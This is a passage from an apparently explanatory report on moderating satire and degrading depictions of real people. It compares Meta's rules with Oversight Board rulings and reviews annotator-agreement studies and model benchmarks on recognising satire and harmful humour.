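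The platform would also need a separate sample of posts that it left up, because a sample of removals can't include posts it should have removed but didn't. The platform was wrong, by the Board's standard, to leave up the councillor and campaigner videos, and only the people who reported them could expose those mistakes.

### Meta's rules applied to A to D

| | Meta's rules as Meta reads them | What the Board's rulings suggest |
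|---|---|---|
| A, politician as animal | Stays up, unless the animal is an attack on ethnicity, religion or a similar trait | The same |
| B, realistic video of a minister | Stays up, perhaps without a label if it looks like a joke | Stays up, but more likely with a "High Risk" label |
| C, the same kind of video of a volunteer | May well stay up, even if she reports it | Comes down if it ridicules her |
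| D, sexualised protest image | Comes down if she is nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose | The same |

B is safer on Facebook than in a German court, because Meta does not protect adult public figures from manipulated imagery as such. If the minister's absurd remark is about a foreign country's tax policy, the dispute will be about labels, but if it accuses an ethnic group of being criminals, the clip could be removed for the same reason as the councillor's.

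The Board's ruling helps the volunteer in C, but less than it first appears to, because the campaigner in that ruling had suffered a wave of abuse about her body and her religion. A single clip that makes the volunteer appear to say something silly about the charity's accounts would be a weaker case of harassment. The clip would also fall outside the manipulated-imagery rule until Meta widens that rule.

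On D, Meta is closer to the German courts than to *Falwell*. Its rule on sexualised photoshop also covers drawings, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could mistake the image for a photograph. A caption about protest might support an appeal under the satire exception, but Meta told the Board that it considers such images inherently derogatory. Otto Mühl's painting, which the Strasbourg court protected, seems to fit the rule's definition exactly.

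## How consistently people label satire and insult

Judges and the Oversight Board can spend months on one picture. Evaluators who want to score a model on thousands of pictures need faster decisions, so they usually pay people to label the pictures. Researchers have measured how well such raters agree about sarcasm, humour, hostility and harm. No published study appears to measure how well they agree on whether a depiction of a real person is satire, degrading or both, so any estimate has to come from research on those related questions.

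Sarcasm has the longest record of labeling research. A sarcastic remark means something other than what it literally states, usually as criticism, and satirists often use it. But people are also sarcastic about everyday annoyances such as late trains, and a rater who identifies sarcasm in a caption still has to decide whether the picture demeans anyone.

### Sarcasm in English and in Yorùbá

*Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (Swanson, Lukin and colleagues, 2017) used 10,003 replies from online arguments about subjects such as gun control, abortion and evolution. Five to seven people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each reply. They were deliberately given no definition of sarcasm. Alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.23 for sarcasm and 0.68 for disagreement, so the raters could agree about these conversations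 when the question was easier.

The team then picked 600 replies, two-thirds of them borderline, and collected many more judgements on each. Alpha rose only to 0.387, but the judgements on some replies changed sharply. One person had answered a complaint about the "gay agenda" with "And this is a bad thing?" None of the first six raters called this sarcastic, but 52% of the larger group did. After a news story about a student who killed a burglar with a samurai sword, another person remarked that such things would never happen if only civilians had no guns. Only two of the first five raters saw the sarcasm, but everyone in the larger group did. So the level of agreement in a panel of five or six can differ greatly from that in a larger group.

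Agreement was much higher in *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), where three native speakers labelled 436 short texts in Yorùbá, a West African language. All three had linguistic expertise, and the guidelines had been piloted on 20 practice examples. The raters were unanimous on 83% of the texts, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.77.

The raters still had different thresholds. The strictest called 31% of the texts sarcastic and the most generous called 46%. In a debriefing, they said they recognised the same signs of sarcasm but wanted different amounts of evidence. If a platform sent each post to only one rater, the most generous would label about 50% more posts sarcastic than the strictest.

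### Guidelines, culture or easier texts

Jimoh and colleagues credit their protocol and the raters' cultural knowledge for the raters' agreement. The texts may also have been easier to label. About two-thirds were professionally edited pieces from the BBC's Yorùbá news service, whereas the English replies came from the middle of arguments between strangers. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the same material, but there is some evidence about each.

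Culture seems to affect how people label tweets. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes an experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled. Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than people of the same nationality did. Two Indian raters also disagreed more often than two Americans, so training in linguistics apparently didn't make up for cultural unfamiliarity with the jokes.

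The best evidence that guidelines improve agreement comes from *MOMENTA* (2021), a project on detecting harmful memes. Its raters practised on 100 memes about US politics, with an average kappa of just 0.27. They discussed their disagreements, relabelled the same memes and reached 0.71. Kappa was still 0.68 on the full collection, so they had learned a rule they could apply to new memes and were not just remembering what they had agreed.

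Discussion improved agreement less for *New Yorker* cartoons. In *NYK-MS*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) divided 12 raters into four groups and asked whether each cartoon, shown with three captions, had a deeper meaning, either metaphor or sarcasm. Nine of the 12 kappas between pairs of raters were below 0.2. After an online discussion, the kappas ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, but the raters revisited only the 425 cartoons on which their group had split, so agreement could hardly have fallen. They became unanimous on 145 of those, or 34%, compared with the 25% expected if three people answered yes or no at random. Either the cartoons were hard, or discussing two examples per group was not enough.

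Part of the gap between studies arises because kappa is lower, for the same rate of agreement, when most texts get the same label. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets, also had three raters per text. They were unanimous about sarcasm on 80% of the tweets, almost as often as the Yorùbá speakers, but kappa was only 0.53. If the raters had a yes-or-no choice, these figures imply that they called about one tweet in six sarcastic, compared with roughly four texts in ten in the Yorùbá study. With the Arabic mix of labels, the Yorùbá raters' level of unanimity would have given a kappa of only about 0.6.

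Evaluators can raise agreement among raters by training them and choosing people who know the culture. Comparing kappa scores across datasets is much less informative when the datasets contain different proportions of sarcasm.

### Political columns and memes

Studies of political satire don't always measure agreement between annotators. *Annotating Satire in Italian Political Commentaries with Appraisal Theory*, by Stingo and Delmonte, reports no agreement figure. It covers more than 100 newspaper columns by Michele Serra and Maria Novella Oppo, who often mocked named politicians. Stingo and Delmonte tagged each evaluative phrase as an emotion, a judgement of people's conduct or an assessment of things, and as positive or negative. This is a useful way to describe how harsh a satirist is. Oppo averaged 17 negative judgements of people per column and Serra nine.

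Annotators could probably also apply one of its rules consistently without noticing the sarcasm, which is the difficult part. The rule normally required them to label a phrase by its literal meaning, so the word "elegant" in Oppo's sarcastic "famous elegant dinners" counts as positive, although the longer phrase around it counts as negative.

*Hate Me Not* (Rajput, Rai and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to the four test depictions because it used memes about politicians. It collected them by searching for images with the names of well-known Indian politicians, activists and journalists. Three raters sorted the memes into satirical, hate-inducing and non-offensive, and agreed about as closely as the Yorùbá speakers did. But a meme counted as hate-inducing only if it contained a sexist or racist barb against a minority, a stereotype or a hateful hashtag, so there was no separate label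 for a meme that humiliated one politician without referring to any group. The raters also had to choose a single label, so a rater who considered D's sexualised image a sexist barb would have been unable to label it satire as well.

*MOMENTA* has the opposite problem of defining harm too broadly. Its guidelines cover attacks on individuals, and the collection is full of memes about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Barack Obama. But the guidelines count "mocking or ridiculing a person or an idea" as harm and say that harm can take the form of satire. Nearly all political satire is harmful by that definition. The high kappa shows that people can apply the definition, but it doesn't measure whether they can tell satire from degradation. The project also excluded cartoons because AI systems often struggle with them, so A would never have reached the raters.

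Two other datasets have a narrower focus. *ArPoMeme* (2026) covers Arabic political memes, and its three raters judged whether each meme was political at all and whether it showed hostility towards an opposing group. On whether a meme was political, kappa was only 0.27 even though all three raters agreed on 95% of the memes. Almost every meme was political, and this imbalance lowers kappa, as it did with the Arabic tweets. *D-HUMOR* (2025) covers dark humour, meaning jokes about subjects such as death and disability. Its raters agreed more on whether a meme contained dark humour than on how intense it was.

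| Study | Material | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajput and colleagues | 1,218 Indian political memes, three raters | Satirical, hate-inducing or non-offensive? | 0.78 |
| *MOMENTA* | Memes about US politics, three raters each | Very harmful, partially harmful or harmless? | 0.68 |
| *ArPoMeme* | 100 Arabic political memes, three raters | Hostile towards an out-group? | 0.51 |
| *D-HUMOR* | Memes with and without dark humour | Is there dark humour? | 0.70 |
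| *D-HUMOR* | The same collection | How intense is it? | 0.59 |

The drop between the last two rows is relevant to degradation because degradation is also a matter of degree. Most people would see that D is at least somewhat humiliating, but they would probably agree less on whether it is humiliating enough to remove, which is what a moderator has to decide. The figures themselves don't apply to degrading depictions of real people, because dark humour need not be about a real person.

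### Politics and who the joke is on

Some disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters, and political views are a likely one. Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit on *The Colbert Report* and rarely broke character, which made the programme a good test case. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, showed 332 American students a three-minute clip in which he interviews the radio host Amy Goodman and calls her a "super liberal lefty". The more conservative the students were, the more they thought that Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about liberals. Conservatives and liberals didn't differ significantly in how funny they found him.

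In WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre explained that the conservative students knew it was satire and that he was parodying a conservative, but thought liberals were his real target. Some press reports instead took the result to mean that conservatives had missed the joke. Raters like these students would agree on the label "satire" but disagree about its target, which can decide a case, as it did with the two-buttons meme.

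Ideology had a modest effect, explaining about 6% of the variation in the students' answers beyond what their sex, race, age, income, party and viewing habits explained. Women were more likely than men to think that Colbert was sincere, and this difference was larger than the difference associated with four steps on the seven-step ideology scale. Unfamiliarity with the programme can't explain much of the disagreement, because about 95% of the students watched it at least sometimes. Still, these were students at one university watching one clip, and a less deadpan comedian might have divided them less.

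A much larger experiment found even weaker effects of politics, though it used plain statements instead of satire. For *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance only for the Dutch part. Participants read sentences about what a party had said and judged whether the party was for or against something. Some sentences gave a clear position, such as Democrats wanting a tax on carbon emissions, while others gave no direction, such as Democrats wanting to implement carbon policy "differently".

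How far a participant's politics were from the party's made almost no difference to how often they identified its position correctly. It mattered a little when the sentences were vague, but in different ways in the two countries. Vagueness itself mattered far more, because most people who read a vague sentence gave the party a position it hadn't stated. In an exploratory analysis, about 85% did so when they saw the party's name and 80% when an X replaced it.

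People seem to fill gaps with what they already believe about the speaker. If they do the same with satire, a rater who thinks the minister in B is a fool will more readily believe that he confused two countries. This is a guess, since nobody in this experiment judged a joke. LaMarre and colleagues provide the only direct evidence here that politics affects how people read satire, but they asked about the satirist's sincerity. A politician's supporters seem likely to be quicker than opponents to call a caricature degrading, but neither experiment tested this.

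### What the author meant

Raters also disagree with authors about what is sarcastic. To measure this, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had posted. The users had to explain the sarcasm and rephrase the tweet without it. After quality checks, the dataset contained 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

Three outsiders then labelled part of the collection. The researchers had chosen raters of the same country and gender to limit cultural differences, but the kappas between them were only 0.36 to 0.39. Their majority verdict compares with the authors' own labels as follows:

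| | Raters saw sarcasm | Raters saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The raters missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets that their writers intended as sarcastic. They labelled 111 tweets sarcastic, including 50 (45%) that their writers had not intended that way.

That second percentage would be worse where sarcasm is rarer. The raters saw sarcasm in about 13% of the tweets that had none. If only 5% of a platform's posts were sarcastic and the raters made errors at the same rates, then in 1,000 posts they would correctly spot about 35 of the 50 sarcastic ones and wrongly label about 128 others as sarcastic. Nearly four in five of their "sarcastic" labels would be wrong by the authors' standard.

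A linguist classed 82 of the 777 sarcastic tweets as satire, meaning tweets that appear to support someone while mocking them. Oprea and Magdy don't report how often raters missed these. Their study is good evidence that readers misjudge intention, but most of the examples they print are about everyday things, such as dieting and bad driving, so it is very weak evidence about insults to public figures.

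Losing a label makes the problem worse. Another research team had collected tweets with tags such as #sarcasm and removed the tags before raters saw the tweets. Oprea and Magdy checked the tweets that were still online and found that raters had called 58% of the originally tagged ones not sarcastic. Some of the tweeters may have been writing about sarcasm rather than using it, but others had probably relied on the tag to make the joke clear. Kohls's video of Kamala Harris also lost its label.

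Evaluators could have authors label their own work, which fits rules that depend on intent, such as Meta's satire exception. But these labels may be less reliable when someone is appealing a removal, because that person has more to gain by lying than the Twitter users did when describing their old tweets.

### The same rater two weeks later

Raters don't always agree with themselves either. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 American crowd workers labelled 50 texts in each of four tasks, then repeated the work two weeks later. They judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word referred to anything. They gave the same answer 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% of the time for offence, the task closest to insult.

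The researchers chose texts that earlier raters had disagreed on, so people would presumably label ordinary posts more consistently. But a benchmark for satire would also need hard items, because everyone can label the easy ones.

In the offence task, two different raters agreed with each other 68.3% of the time, only six percentage points less often than one rater agreed with their own earlier rating. If raters had differed from one another only because each person's answers varied randomly, the two figures would have been about the same. So on these texts, lasting differences of opinion seem to have added fairly little to the disagreement that random variation alone would produce. An evaluator who saw only the first ratings could easily mistake much of that variation for a conflict of values.

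The researchers had also hoped to use repeat ratings to sort difficult texts into subjective and ambiguous ones. They expected people to disagree with each other about both kinds, but to contradict their own earlier ratings only on the ambiguous texts. This didn't work. Two researchers sorted the texts by hand, but their categories didn't match the pattern of the ratings, and the two barely agreed with each other.

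Satire was not among the four tasks, and very few studies check whether raters give the same answers when asked again. The team searched the main archive of computational linguistics, which holds more than 80,000 papers, and found only 56 relevant papers that reported this. This would be easy to do for satire. An evaluator could show each rater 50 of the same cartoons again two weeks later and report the share of changed answers next to kappa.

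### When raters agree and are wrong

When raters miss the same thing, their labels still agree. If ten memes in a collection of 100 refer to an old scandal that neither of two raters has heard of, both raters pass all ten, and all ten count as agreements.

In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors while raters were still labelling. The raters searched memes for 22 persuasion techniques, including name-calling and smears. Two people labelled each meme separately and then settled on final labels with a third. Every week an expert in argumentation checked about 100 finished memes and discussed the mistakes with the team.

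Even after the raters had settled their differences, the expert found that they had missed 1,102 techniques and marked 706 that were not there. In another 193 cases, they had marked the right words but named the wrong technique. The raters were not reliably closer to the expert in weeks when they agreed more with each other. With only about a dozen weeks to compare, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but the large number of shared omissions is hard to dismiss.

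Settling differences between raters brought the labels closer to the expert's. Individual raters' kappas with the expert averaged between 0.13 and 0.38 over the weeks, while those of the final labels were between 0.46 and 0.61. The expert's feedback also reduced the number of techniques that raters wrongly identified. It did less to reduce the number they missed, and they continued to miss smears and name-calling throughout the project. This makes degradation harder to measure, because these two techniques are the closest of the 22 to personal insult.

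The way researchers calculate agreement can hide such errors. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), which describes an earlier dataset of the same kind, reports an average alpha of 0.77, with individual raters ranging from 0.56 to 0.91. These figures compare each rater's answers with the final consolidated labels, not with the other raters' answers, and would not reveal a smear that all the raters had overlooked.

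Bassi and colleagues treat the expert's labels as correct, which is reasonable for techniques with written definitions, though the expert could still make mistakes. Other subjects may have no expert whose labels can be treated this way. In *Are You Serious?* (Hemm, Kübler and colleagues, 2024), students and experts labelled texts about conspiracy theories, and even the experts agreed little on basic questions. Satire may be similar, since a cartoonist and a libel lawyer could both claim expertise in the same picture and still label it differently.

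## How well models recognise satire and separate it from abuse

Researchers use human labels like these to test whether models can recognise satire, explain its target and point, and judge whether it is harmful. The best models now explain English-language jokes well. There is much less evidence about whether they notice satire without being told to expect it. Their scores on harm depend heavily on what each test counts as harmful.

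### Recognising satire

*YesBut* (Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is an early test with pictures. It contains 2,547 images, 1,084 of them satirical. Each satirical image shows an ordinary scene next to one that undercuts it. Models had to say whether each image was satirical, explain why, and choose the missing half of an image from two options. In November 2024, the models did poorly on all three tasks. Calling every image non-satirical would have been right 57% of the time on the first task, so moderate accuracy on such a collection can be very weak evidence that a model recognises satire.

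Since then, researchers have mostly moved on from detecting satire to explaining it. Jiang, Xue and colleagues dismiss detection as the easy part in *SatireDecoder*, a 2026 conference paper. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) also treats the background knowledge needed to explain a joke as the main difficulty. But it mentions that earlier classifiers trained to tell satire from fake news had learned the style of the articles rather than the joke, which is a reason for caution. A satirical newspaper has a recognisable style, whereas a deadpan clip like B may look like any other video of a minister.

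The explanation tests below can't show whether models recognise satire on their own, because in all of them the model is told that it is looking at a joke or at satire. A moderation model isn't told this. Even when they were told, the small models that Gupta and colleagues tested often repeated an article's invented people and events as if they were real.

### Explaining the joke

Jiang and colleagues had three people judge models' explanations of 100 *YesBut* images. The judges accepted 58% of the explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 61% of those from Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model from 2025. They accepted 15% of those from Kosmos-2, the weakest model.

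Much of the difficulty was in perceiving visual details. One image shows expensive football boots beside a player whose shot goes wide, and viewers must notice the miss to get the joke. To help the models catch such details, the team used separate programs to list the objects in each half of the image, caption each half and compare the two. The model then reasoned through the image several times, and the team kept the attempt that best matched the lists and captions. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose to 71%, and that of LLaVA, an older model, rose from 26% to 62%. Without the matching step, LLaVA reached only 43%.

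In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested models without requiring them to interpret images. Their test, HumorBench, gives models a written description of a cartoon and its caption. It covers about 300 cartoons, mostly *New Yorker*-style, with 499 points in total that correct explanations must include. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that the caption also means the animal.

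In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 covered about 80%. On the 100 points that models missed most often, o3 scored 60%.

GPT-4o graded the answers. It passed about 15% of those that human experts judged wrong and failed about 7% of those they judged right. Narad and colleagues conclude that their scores are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow, because good models give many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 answers right. The grader would fail about six of these and pass about one of the eight wrong answers, giving a score of 87. So o3 may have done better than its published score.

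The points that models missed are more worrying for moderation. In one cartoon, a distressed elf in Santa's workshop looks up from a laptop and says that a message from Santa "goes way, way beyond jolly". The joke is that Santa is a boss making an inappropriate advance on an employee, and no model recognised this. A similar insinuation about a real employer could be defamatory, and a model that misses it would have no basis for checking whether the cartoon makes a factual claim.

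These failures may not last. Models that scored higher on general reasoning tests also tended to score higher on HumorBench. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained to reason only on science and mathematics problems, did nearly as well as R1, which had broader training. Models therefore seem to get better at explaining jokes as their general reasoning improves, so scores from mid-2025 are probably out of date.

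The October 2026 study of satirical news by Gupta and colleagues covers much newer models. It uses 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from its Australian counterpart, *The Betoota Advocate*, which relies on local politics and slang. Models had to name the real event, person or phenomenon that each article satirised and explain how the satire worked, and they could search the web first. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked both answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average marks on *Betoota* articles under a plain prompt.

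| Model | Satire's target | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 1.68 to 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.08 | 4.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.48 | 4.98 |

The small models were tested on 500 articles and the GPT-5.6 models on 100. With a second prompt, models had to treat the article's narrator as unreliable and explain what the narrator says, what the author really believes, and how the gap between the two creates the satire. This raised the small models' explanation scores considerably, with Llama-3.1-8B going from 2.83 to 3.57. But a prompt with the same steps and no mention of narrators usually helped even more, so the steps probably mattered more than the theory of unreliable narration. Both GPT-5.6 models scored 5.00 for explanation with the narrator prompt.

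### What a perfect mark shows

The perfect marks show that good answers can score well under this marking scheme. The small models were given the same prompts and marked by the same judge, so their low marks reflect weaker answers, at least in the judge's assessment. But the test can't rank two models that both score 5.00, or show whether a later model improves on them.

The marks also don't show that the explanations are true. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was given the article and the answer but no verified account of the events behind the joke, so it could have accepted a confident wrong guess about an Australian minister. It may also favour longer answers that use the vocabulary of the prompt. The GPT-5.6 models could search the web but usually didn't.

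To check the judge, the three researchers rated 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B but none from GPT-5.6. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for the satire's target and 0.36 for the quality of the explanation. These figures describe the reliability of the three raters' average, and imply about 0.54 for the target and 0.16 for the explanation for a single rater.

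Part of the disagreement may come from one rater scoring more harshly throughout, which this measure counts as disagreement. Gemini 3 Flash's scores followed the raters' average reasonably well on both questions, with a correlation of 0.68. Still, a 5 for explanation mainly means that one AI judge found nothing to criticise, using a scale that people apply inconsistently.

The marks for the target are more informative, because people agree on them better and even GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of 5. The target also matters more to a moderator. The Oversight Board's decision on the two-buttons meme depended on whether the user was mocking the Turkish government or agreeing with it, which even a good explanation of how the meme works would not have settled.

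### Harmful jokes in two languages

A model can understand a joke and still misjudge whether it is harmful. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, March 2026) is the broadest test of this second judgement. It uses 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 images and 1,202 short videos in English and Arabic, including some videos that can be understood without language. Seven volunteers labelled every item as safe or harmful, and the majority decided. They also divided the harmful jokes into explicit ones, with profanity or graphic imagery for example, and implicit ones, whose harmful meaning the audience has to work out.

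Models only had to classify each joke as harmful or not. The table shows the most and least accurate models for each kind of material, and how much of the implicit and explicit harm the most accurate one detected.

| Material | Most accurate | Implicit harm caught | Explicit harm caught | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | GPT-5.2, 90.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% | Jais-13B-Chat, 58.5% |
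| Arabic text | GPT-5.2, 83.4% | 71.9% | 85.6% | Jais-13B-Chat, 50.7% |
| English images | GPT-5.2, 74.7% | 49.7% | 88.5% | Llama 3.2 Vision, 60.6% |
| Arabic images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.2% | 41.9% | 68.7% | LLaVA-NeXT, 33.5% |

The results for implicit harm in images matter most for caricature, where the insult is rarely explicit. GPT-5.2 caught nearly nine in ten of the English images with explicit harm but only half of those with implicit harm. The fake video of the health campaigner eating junk food would count as implicit, since nobody in it mentions her weight.

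Sharshar and colleagues emphasise the share of harmful jokes that a model catches, because they consider missing a harmful joke worse than flagging a safe one. That share can be misleading on its own. ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, caught 92% of the implicit harm in Arabic text and 98% of the explicit harm, more than GPT-5.2 did. But its overall accuracy was only 55.8%. Together, these figures imply that it also flagged about 76% of the safe jokes, compared with about 12% for GPT-5.2. LLaVA-NeXT caught no harmful images in either language, and its accuracy was exactly what it would have been if it had labelled every image safe.

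The video results are harder to use. Only 165 of the 1,202 videos are safe, so a model that called every video harmful would be 86% accurate. The best model, GPT-5 Pro, was 69.4% accurate. The paper also reports an F1 score of 80.2% for it, supposedly averaged over the harmful and safe classes. F1 combines the share of harmful videos a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. The average F1 over two classes can't be higher than the accuracy, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

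How these scores apply to satire depends on how the volunteers understood "harmful", which the paper defines in two ways. Under one definition, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme to demean or target someone. Under the guideline for the volunteers, it only has to contain a sexual, violent, religious or similar theme that could cause discomfort. One printed example, a pun about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to study hard, is labelled "harmful" and even "explicit", although it demeans nobody. Most sharp political satire would also count as harmful under the broader definition.

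This makes one of the more surprising results hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro caught only 10.5% of the implicit harm in English images, compared with 33.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. After reading the outputs, the team concluded that the newer model was more permissive and often treated harmful jokes as benign humour. That is a failure when the joke attacks someone, but the newer model may have been right about jokes that merely mention sex or religion.

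### Jokes mistaken for bullying

Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, tested comments aimed largely at particular people, the creators of four YouTube videos. He chose videos that attracted a lot of abuse, so 1,334 of the 5,080 comments were harmful. Two reviewers agreed on 91% of the comments. The published kappa is 0.83, although this mix of labels would imply about 0.77. In May 2025 he reported these results:

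| Model | Harmful comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.0% | 2.2% |

Claude wrongly removed the fewest comments and wrongly kept the most, and Gemini did the reverse. The harmless comments that models flagged included jokes, exaggeration and memes. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which the reviewers took as hyperbole about a performer. Claude's false alarms were often informal roasts and sarcastic remarks. The models also missed cruel comments phrased as jokes. GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude missed a comment that wanted a creator sent "back to Arkham", the asylum in the Batman stories.

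Most comment sections contain less abuse than these did, so a false-alarm rate of 3.8% would make a larger share of flags wrong there. If only 2% of comments on an ordinary video were harmful, GPT-4.1 would catch about 168 of the 200 harmful ones in 10,000 comments and wrongly flag about 374 others, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes.

The models rarely made the same mistake. Only 12 of the 3,746 harmless comments were flagged by all three. A platform that removed a comment only when all three flagged it would almost never remove a harmless one, though it would miss more abuse.

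The models saw each comment alone and with names replaced by a placeholder. This protects privacy but removes information a moderator would want. All three flagged a comment comparing a video to "UserNameProtected Cobain's remembrance video", which the reviewers considered a remark about style. The full name would have made the comment easier to understand.

### When a model invents the harm

A model may flag a joke because it infers a meaning that isn't there. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) examines models that flag harmful memes and explain their decisions. It uses four collections of memes, on COVID-19, US politics, misogyny and LGBTQ+ issues. The first two come from the project behind *MOMENTA*. All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so other companies' models could behave differently.

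To find invented harm, an AI judge reads the model's explanation without seeing the meme, and must assume that the explanation describes the picture correctly. It labels the harm invented only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful reading. Otherwise, the reading counts as defensible, even if it is overcautious.

Defamation law also uses a reasonable reader, but there a court decides what the publication means to an ordinary audience, and that meaning can protect the satirist. Under the criterion for memes, a model's accusation doesn't count as an invented harm if even one sympathetic reader would accept it. Suppose a model flags cartoon A because it mocks a head of government by drawing him as a pig. The cartoon does mock him, so the reading is defensible. A model could therefore flag every caricature for mockery and never invent a harm in this sense. It would invent one if it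 claimed, say, that the pig was an attack on Muslims when nothing in the cartoon pointed to religion.

The judge also checked for the opposite fault, describing something clearly harmful and then excusing it as a joke. The table shows how often the judge found each fault, as a percentage of the cases where that fault was possible. These results come from a simple prompt that asked the models to describe the meme, reason about it and decide.

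| Model | Politics: invented harm | Politics: harm explained away | Misogyny: invented harm | Misogyny: harm explained away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-VL | 11.0% | 3.0% | 11.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | 9.1% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11.1% | 8.9% | 15.8% | 34.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to invent harm than to overlook it. Their figures support this for memes about politics and COVID-19, but on misogyny all three models were more likely to overlook harm. The comparison also leaves out harm that a model never notices, because the judge counts harm as explained away only if the model has already described it.

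One of the printed examples of invented harm is close to a caricature. The meme shows a public figure made up as a clown, with the caption "We're more Stupid than you give us Credit for." The model flagged it because it could mock the person and upset supporters. The meme is labelled benign, so the model was wrong by that standard. But at least one reasonable reader would surely agree that clown make-up and a belittling caption mock someone, so under the judge's instructions the model's answer should not have counted as invented harm. The paper's formula is broader than those instructions and would count any benign meme that a model flags for a named harm. The simple prompt had also listed mockery as an example of harm, so the model seems to have followed its instructions, which conflicted with the label.

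Models also misidentified the type of target in 20% to 36% of the political memes they correctly flagged as harmful, for example by naming a community when the meme was labelled as targeting an individual. On a platform like Facebook, this error can change which rule applies and whether the target's status as a public figure matters.

The team then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to zoom in on parts of an image when this made its descriptions more accurate. On the political memes, the share of its visual claims that a checking model could confirm rose from 76% to 97%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training rewarded the same sort of check. Describing the images more accurately did little to help the model judge harm. Its accuracy on whether a meme was harmful rose from 57% to 65%, and its score for attributing harm correctly rose from 76.6 to 76.8.

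### Animals that stand for groups

Animal imagery appears both in caricatures of politicians and in racist depictions of whole peoples. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) studied the racist kind in *AnimalFarm*, published in November. They took hateful scenes about Asian, Black, Jewish and Muslim people and used image generators to replace the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or Labubu dolls, producing 4,370 hateful images for testing detectors.

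GPT-5.5 detected 73.9% of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5%. LlavaGuard, an image-safety model, detected 28.0%. In the image pairs the team examined closely, two of the weaker detectors responded less to a racist stereotype once it appeared on an animal, though it was still visible.

The team got much better results by having a model describe the image, rewrite the description with humans in place of the animals, and judge the rewritten scene. This method caught 92.7% of the hateful test images and wrongly flagged only three of 3,650 harmless ones. But the harmless images were everyday, positive or neutral scenes, so the test doesn't measure how often the method would remove a political cartoon. The method also seems badly suited to A. The scenes in the racist images are still hateful with people in place of the animals, but in A the insult is the pig itself, so replacing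 it with a human would leave an ordinary picture of a politician.

The study also tested whether generators would make such images. GPT Image 2 produced hateful images for 66.6% of the written requests, and each of the other seven generators did so for at least 94%. GPT Image 2 produced images more often for requests in Chinese (77.3%) than in English (55.8%). A generator that refused every request would have looked perfect because all the requests were for hateful images, so the results can't show whether more cautious generators also refuse requests for satire.

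Chu and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to content that targets individuals. They may not, because a detector would have to recognise a particular person rather than a stereotype. A model could be good at detecting antisemitic imagery and still fail to identify the minister a cartoon fox represents.

### The missing test

A moderator deciding on D has to know whether the image is satire and, separately, whether it degrades the politician. None of the tests above covers both questions for an identifiable real person. The explanation tests have no labels for harm. Sharshar and colleagues excluded real names from their jokes, Muminovic masked the names, and the hateful animal images target groups rather than individuals.

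The memes about US politics come closest to testing whether models can separate satire from abuse, because many show real politicians. But their labels come from *MOMENTA*, which counts ridicule as a harm, so a model that matched every label might still be unable to tell a harsh joke about a politician from an attempt to humiliate one.

The tests also never change only the person depicted. An evaluator would have to show a model matched pairs of such clips and compare its answers to find out whether it distinguishes the minister in B from the volunteer in C. The evaluator could test captions the same way, by showing D with and without its claim to be a protest.

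The scores also apply only to the models tested. The most recent results here are for GPT-5.6 on explaining satire, from October 2026, and GPT-5.5 on detecting hateful images, from November 2026. The latest results on jokes that may be harmful are for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from March 2026. Companies have released stronger models since then, which may well do better on implicit harm, where GPT-5.2 had the most room to improve.

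## Whose standard a model is scored against

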